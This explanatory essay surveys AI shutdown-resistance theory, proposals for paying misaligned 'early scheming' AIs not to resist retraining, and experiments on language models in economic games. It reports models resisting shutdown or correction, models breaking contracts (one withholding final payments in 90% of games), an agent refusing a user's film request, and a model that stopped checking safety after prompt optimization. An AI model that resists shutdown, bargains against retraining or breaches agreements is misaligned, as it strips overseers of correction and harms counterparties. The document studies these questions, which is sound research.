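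The robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone disappears as it becomes confident. This is harmless if the robot is right, and sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the incentive also disappears when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

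A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose useful plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that more value is lost when the robot has more options, so deference may sacrifice more value as tasks become more complex.

The robot may also be uncertain about the wrong things. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The AI is unsure whether opiates or stimulants would satisfy people more, so it studies their reactions. It still resists when people try to stop it from drugging them, because it never doubted that satisfaction was the goal. *Human Control* (2023) makes the point more generally. If such an agent starts with inaccurate assumptions about people's values, they may be unable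 to correct its most important errors by giving it instructions.

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the robot is 80% confident and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting for the human has an expected value of 27.6. If the robot could instead disable the switch and find out for itself whether the plan was good, and doing so reduced its payoff by 2, it would expect 30. Giving the robot better ways to learn what people want, though otherwise welcome, would therefore weaken its reason to defer to them.

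*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences and cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. Thornley proposes designing an agent that has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, such an agent would not have to be uncertain about its objective.

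### Offering the agent a deal

All these designs have to be in place before the agent resists. If a deployed model already confidently pursues its own objective, people may have to offer it something in return for its cooperation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop more dangerous ones built later.

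*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a deal in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People promise to compensate it afterwards if they can verify that it kept its promise and would spend the resources acceptably. The right compensation depends on the AI's objective. More hours for new functions would compensate the software agent, and money would be useful to it only if it could buy those hours.

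The payment needed for an AI to accept a new objective without resisting depends on what it could gain by resisting and whether it believes it will be paid. The table shows the smallest payment the AI would accept, as a share of what it would gain if resistance succeeded. The figures assume that the AI gets nothing if resistance fails and values each additional unit of payment equally.

| Chance that resistance would succeed | AI is sure of payment | AI thinks payment is 50% likely | AI thinks payment is 10% likely |
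|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | No payment is enough |

Weak systems will accept much less in return for not resisting, which is a reason to make deals early. Redwood Research also expects people to have to offer more generous terms if the AI doubts that they will keep their promises.

The AI has good reasons for doubt. Once it has done its part, people would rather keep the resources, and it has no standing to sue. *Being honest with AIs*, another Redwood Research post, points out that people control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, so the AI may not be able to tell whether an offer is real. A developer could show it a forged contract, for example. Testing models with fake opportunities to misbehave makes this worse, because a model that has learned to expect such tests may mistake a real offer for a test.

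A developer may promise an agent something in return for accepting a new objective. If the revision succeeds, the retrained model no longer has the objective that made the promise valuable, so no one who cares about the promise is left to enforce it.

Legal rights are one possible answer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that people and misaligned AI systems could then trade for mutual benefit, which would give both a reason to avoid conflict. A court could enforce a promise to an AI as it does a promise to a company. But the AI would have to trust governments not to repeal its rights once they had what they wanted from it. The property it accumulated would also increase its bargaining power in the next negotiation.

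A developer could instead hand the payment in advance to an independent foundation with a duty to use it as agreed. The developer could not take the money back, and human trustees could go to court on the AI's behalf. The AI would still have to trust the trustees and be able to check that the foundation exists. Checking should be easier for an agent that works on the open internet than for one that sees only what its developer shows it, because the developer would have to fake much more than a document to deceive it.

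*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes the credibility problem as more tractable than earlier posts suggested. It favours deals that both sides can complete and verify in the near future, so that neither side has to rely on a long-term promise. These deals work best when people can quickly check what the AI provides. They can soon confirm that an AI has found a particular fault in a program, but checking that it has behaved well for two years takes at least two years, and some misconduct may come to light only after that.

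Even a promise that the AI fully believed might not motivate it to be safe and useful, which Nardo treats as a separate question from whether the promise is credible. An AI that wanted everything or nothing, for example, would refuse any share. Payment also rewards the ability to resist if developers become known for paying systems that might resist, as in the buyout example.

A developer might pay a model to admit that it is misaligned. Commenters on *Making deals with early schemers* doubt that the model could always prove it, and without proof the admission would not persuade sceptics. One suggests paying something for the admission and more for convincing evidence. The larger payment matters because a well-aligned model might also confess, either to collect the reward or because it had learned in training to say what people seem to want.

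The developer could buy the model's consent to a new objective by paying it before retraining, while it still values the payment. But the model might take the payment and resist anyway. Dividing the change into small steps, with a payment before each, would limit what either side could lose if the other broke the agreement. It is unclear whether training can change a model's objective in such small steps, or whether either side could verify that a step had worked.

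## How language models behave under contracts

To test whether payments, promises or threats influence language models, researchers have begun giving models roles in the games that economists use to study people. When the prompt states the payoffs and the model chooses among a few options, the results often agree with contract theory. There is much less evidence on whether incentives make a model work harder at a real task.

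In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed treating language models as simulated people and obtained results qualitatively similar to those of several classic experiments. In the same year, Phelps and Ranson ran principal-agent games with language models. A Substack post by sphelps, *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, gives a simple example of a conflict between a user and an agent: the user wanted to watch a Nazi propaganda film, but the agent chose a romantic comedy and cited OpenAI's ethical guidelines.

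### Three possible explanations

If a model works when the success payment in the worked example is 25 and coasts when it is 10, as the theory predicts, it may be following its instructions. Prompts in these experiments usually tell the model to maximise profit, so it may just calculate which action earns the most.

The model may instead be imitating people, since its training data contain many accounts of people who worked harder for better pay. The data also contain economics textbooks, so the model might reproduce the standard answer without working it out.

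It may also have stable preferences of its own, meaning tendencies that came from training and persist across different prompts.

A principal should act differently in each case. If instructions explain the response, whoever writes the prompt decides what motivates the model. A firm could then tell its own model to be careful without offering it anything. Contracts would matter mainly when another company writes the prompt, because the model then pursues that company's interests. If the model imitates people, the principal can use whatever works on people, including appeals to fairness. If the model has stable preferences, the principal has to find out what they are.

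To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can change the goal in the prompt, choose a game in which people are known to depart from the theory, or change the numbers so that the textbook answer is wrong. A model that repeatedly gives up its stated payoff for the same purpose in different settings probably has a preference that did not come from the prompt.

### An investment that people make and models do not

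Hold-up is a good test of imitation because people invest more than the theory predicts. In the earlier example, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raises its value to one buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game 1,440 times, across 96 business scenarios, three model pairings and five sets of terms. The table compares how often the models invested as sellers with how often people did in Hoppe and Schmitz's study.

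| Terms | Theory predicts investment? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| $15,000 named as a usual price, binding no one | No | Not tested | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make its own offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the buyer can renegotiate. The seller gains by adapting the product only if the buyer cannot renegotiate. In a separate test, buyers who learned that the seller had adapted the product offered at most $1,000 for it.

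These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models were imitating ordinary people. But the models could still have been recalling a textbook, which would give the same answer as the theory. Yao and colleagues therefore ran 384 more games with new numbers. Suppose the product is worth $20,000 to the buyer without adaptation, and the option price is $15,000. The buyer will buy it anyway, so adapting only adds to the seller's costs. A seller that merely remembered that options protect investment would still adapt, but none of the 48 sellers in games like this did.

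Another variant set the option price below the cost of adapting. Only nine games reached the seller's decision, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus never adapted. Sol always refused to sign as the seller, which cost it nothing but left this part of the test incomplete.

Yao and colleagues also removed the sentence that told the models to maximise profit, and the sellers' investment choices stayed the same. The models did not need the explicit instruction, but they may still have inferred the goal from the rest of the prompt, which made each model a firm's sales or procurement agent and listed what each side would earn. A better test would be to state a different goal, such as keeping the customer for many years, and see whether the seller then invested.

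Weaker models were less predictable. In another game, the buyer made the investment and then offered a price to a simple program that would accept almost anything. Opus and Sol made the best investment every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, earned on average about $89,000 less than the $137,000 it could have, mostly because it offered far more than it had to. When the prompt explained the program's rule, the shortfall fell to $37,000. The explanation also helped Claude Haiku 5.5. A contract may therefore fail with a small model because the model does not work out the consequences, even if it is trying to earn as much as it can.

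Yao and colleagues conclude that a firm whose agent invests in a relationship with another firm's agent should use an option that rules out renegotiation, if both can commit to that. Their evidence comes from two main models in one-shot games, and the human figures come from a separate experiment with different procedures. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers still lack established guidelines for such experiments, so details of the prompt may matter, though two wordings produced the same investment choices in the hold-up games.

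Models can still resemble people in other ways. *Engineering Simplicity* finds that the way a game is presented affects models in the same direction as it affects people. Models played better when the description made the incentives clear, and worse when the prompt asked them to plan ahead. They may be imitating people, or some presentations may make a problem harder for anyone to solve.

### Relying on a promise

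A principal can motivate an agent with a legally enforceable payment or with a bonus that the agent must trust it to pay. A self-interested principal needs the enforceable contract, but people sometimes keep such promises and expect others to keep them.

Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) studied this choice in *The AI Agent's Dilemma*, which used language models as principals. Yao and colleagues report that the models chose enforceable incentive contracts where human principals often chose bonus contracts based on trust. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, relied on enforceable contracts even more.

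This is further evidence that models don't simply imitate people, but it doesn't show whether they differ from people because of their instructions or their preferences. The evidence is also about how models design contracts, and a model that writes a strict contract for others might not need one itself. A firm that lets a model draft its contracts may lose some of the benefits of trust, particularly if the other party is a person who would have kept an informal agreement.

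### Helping a teammate at a loss

Some models do not maximise the payoff described in their prompt even when they understand it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a text game about teamwork. Each player chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a teammate can find out which one. To do so, the teammate must pay for a query and give up the chance to earn a reward of its own.

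The cleanest version fixes the teammate's behaviour, so that a query always makes the team succeed. Success is worth 1 in total, and a player who skips the query earns 0.35 for certain. If *k* is the cost of the query, a player gains by making it only if its share of the team's reward is greater than

0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.1, for example, the player needs a share of more than 45%. The team gains 0.55 from the query whatever the share, so a player with a smaller share faces the usual moral hazard problem, because most of the benefit of its effort goes to others.

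Each model made 3,015 decisions with different shares and costs. The table shows how often three of the models made the query when their share was near the predicted threshold.

| Model | 0.05 below the threshold | At the threshold | 0.05 above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their stated payoff closely. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, made the query in 97.9% of the cases where this reduced its own payoff, even though it had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some of the models' explanations acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the teammate from an unsafe choice. Malenfant considers this consistent with a policy of putting safety first.

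This experiment comes closest, of those covered here, to showing a preference that the prompt did not supply. Fable may still be imitating people, who also help others at their own expense. It is also unclear how stable the preference is. When Fable's partner was another model instead of a script, Fable made the query 56% of the time when it was free, 6% of the time when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.4. But success then also depended on the partner, so Fable may have had less reason to think its help would matter.

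Opus's behavior is harder to explain. It made 46% of all the queries that would reduce its payoff, but only 15% of those just below the threshold, so it apparently helped more often when helping reduced its payoff more. A model willing to give up a fixed amount of payoff for a teammate's safety would do the opposite.

Malenfant also rewrote the prompts automatically to raise scores. The new prompt raised team success for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, but its use of queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always had the highest stated value, so the model could avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern, and to zero when the unsafe option had the lowest value. A principal who rewards only results may likewise get an agent that stops checking and fails when conditions change.

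### Writing agreements and breaking them

Real agreements usually take longer to carry out than these games. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiate an eleven-week supply contract in ordinary language, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Prices could change, ingredients could spoil and deliveries could go missing.

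The language models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Their contracts were fairly efficient in settings without uncertainty. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple program that gradually lowered its demands did better.

None of the contracts included terms for when something went wrong, such as letting the supplier make up a missed delivery later. The models added such terms when encouraged to in the prompt, but this barely improved the chance that the supplier could fulfil the contract. A firm that lets a model negotiate should therefore check whether the supplier can meet the terms, not only whether the contract covers many possible events.

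Sajja and colleagues then gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out across 4,860 games. Each model played with a program. Only one version of the program enforced the terms, by keeping its side of the contract until the model broke it.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games against this program, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It earned 366 on average, while a program that honored its contracts earned 344. As suppliers, Opus broke 42% of the contracts, Sol 29% and Gemini 16%. A supplier that always tried to comply failed in 2.8% of games. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty does not explain these figures.

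Sajja and colleagues describe this behaviour as uncooperative. Contract theory predicts it when a customer is instructed to maximise its own payoff, no court can enforce the contract, and there will be no future dealings.

Much of this behaviour depends on the models' instructions. The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the models were told not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the other party repeatedly. They also earned less, so a company that wants the extra profit has a reason to leave these instructions out. Its customers cannot see the prompt, so they would be unwise to rely on the model to keep the contract.

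Models also differ in the advice they give about breaking contracts. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five systems on cases where it might be cheaper to break a contract and pay compensation than to perform it. On identical cases, the systems' rates of recommending a breach differed by up to 96 percentage points. Much of this difference must therefore come from the models themselves, which fits the idea that training gives each model its own tendencies. But a model that recommends a breach to others might not break its own agreements, so the results do not show which model would be the most reliable partner.

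### Choosing the best option and trying harder

In all of these games, the model chooses from a list of actions with stated consequences. In the worked example, the agent's effort is instead the care it takes over its work. A model that always picks the most profitable option in a game might not work harder on a program when the prompt offers a reward for success.

Su tested this more directly with two models, 60 tasks and 240 runs. Wording that offered incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. A policy that provided more resources, such as a stronger model, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost.

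Su takes this as evidence that real resources work better as incentives than words do, though extra resources can improve results without motivating the agent. The wording may have failed because the models were already doing their best, which would leave no hidden effort for a contract to bring out. With only 240 runs, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

An experiment on effort would have to let the model do less work. The experimenter might let the model decide how many tests to run on its own code, charge it for each test, and vary the payment for success. The experimenter could then measure effort by counting the tests instead of inferring it from the result. The model would also need some reason to avoid the charge. If that reason were only a sentence in the prompt, the experiment would again test whether the model follows instructions.

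Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that chooses which language model to use and how much text the model may generate. They base the costs and results on real models, but simple learning algorithms make the choices for both principal and agent. These algorithms settle on strategies close to those the theory predicts. This supports using contracts with a supplier that adjusts its service by trial and error, but it is not evidence about how a language model responds to a contract.

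### How long the relationships last

None of the experiments described here lasts long enough to test deferred pay or reputation. The hold-up games use a prompt in which the parties will never meet again, and the teammates in Malenfant's game cooperate on a single problem at a time. Su's series of 3,000 tasks was longer but used only simulated agents.

The eleven-week supply contract gives some evidence about short relationships. A customer that stopped paying early would have lost the remaining deliveries, and Sol typically waited until it had received everything before withholding a payment. An agent with a continuation value should behave this way when it knows the final date. The prompts about repeated dealings also reduced breaches, but they only described a future relationship. The games still ended as before, so the models could not gain more business by keeping an agreement.

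The two-task example could provide a direct test. Suppose a success on the first task pays 15. If the agent will get the second task anyway, effort on the first adds 0.4 × 15 = 6 to its expected pay and costs 10, so it should not make the effort. If the agent gets the second task, worth 12.5 to it, only by succeeding on the first, effort adds 0.4 × 27.5 = 11, more than the cost, so it should make the effort. The first task pays the same in both cases, so any difference in effort must come from the prospect of the second.

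An experimenter could run this test with a prompt that asks for profit, one that asks for good service and one that states no goal. If the model responded only under the profit prompt, its instructions would be the likely reason. If it responded under all three, that would suggest a tendency it already had, although this could still be imitation of people, most of whom would respond the same way.

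To test reputation, an experimenter would have to extend the series to dozens of tasks and give the model a memory of them. New principals would see the model's record before deciding whether to hire it. Some would then break their promises, so the experimenter could see whether the model kept working for them.
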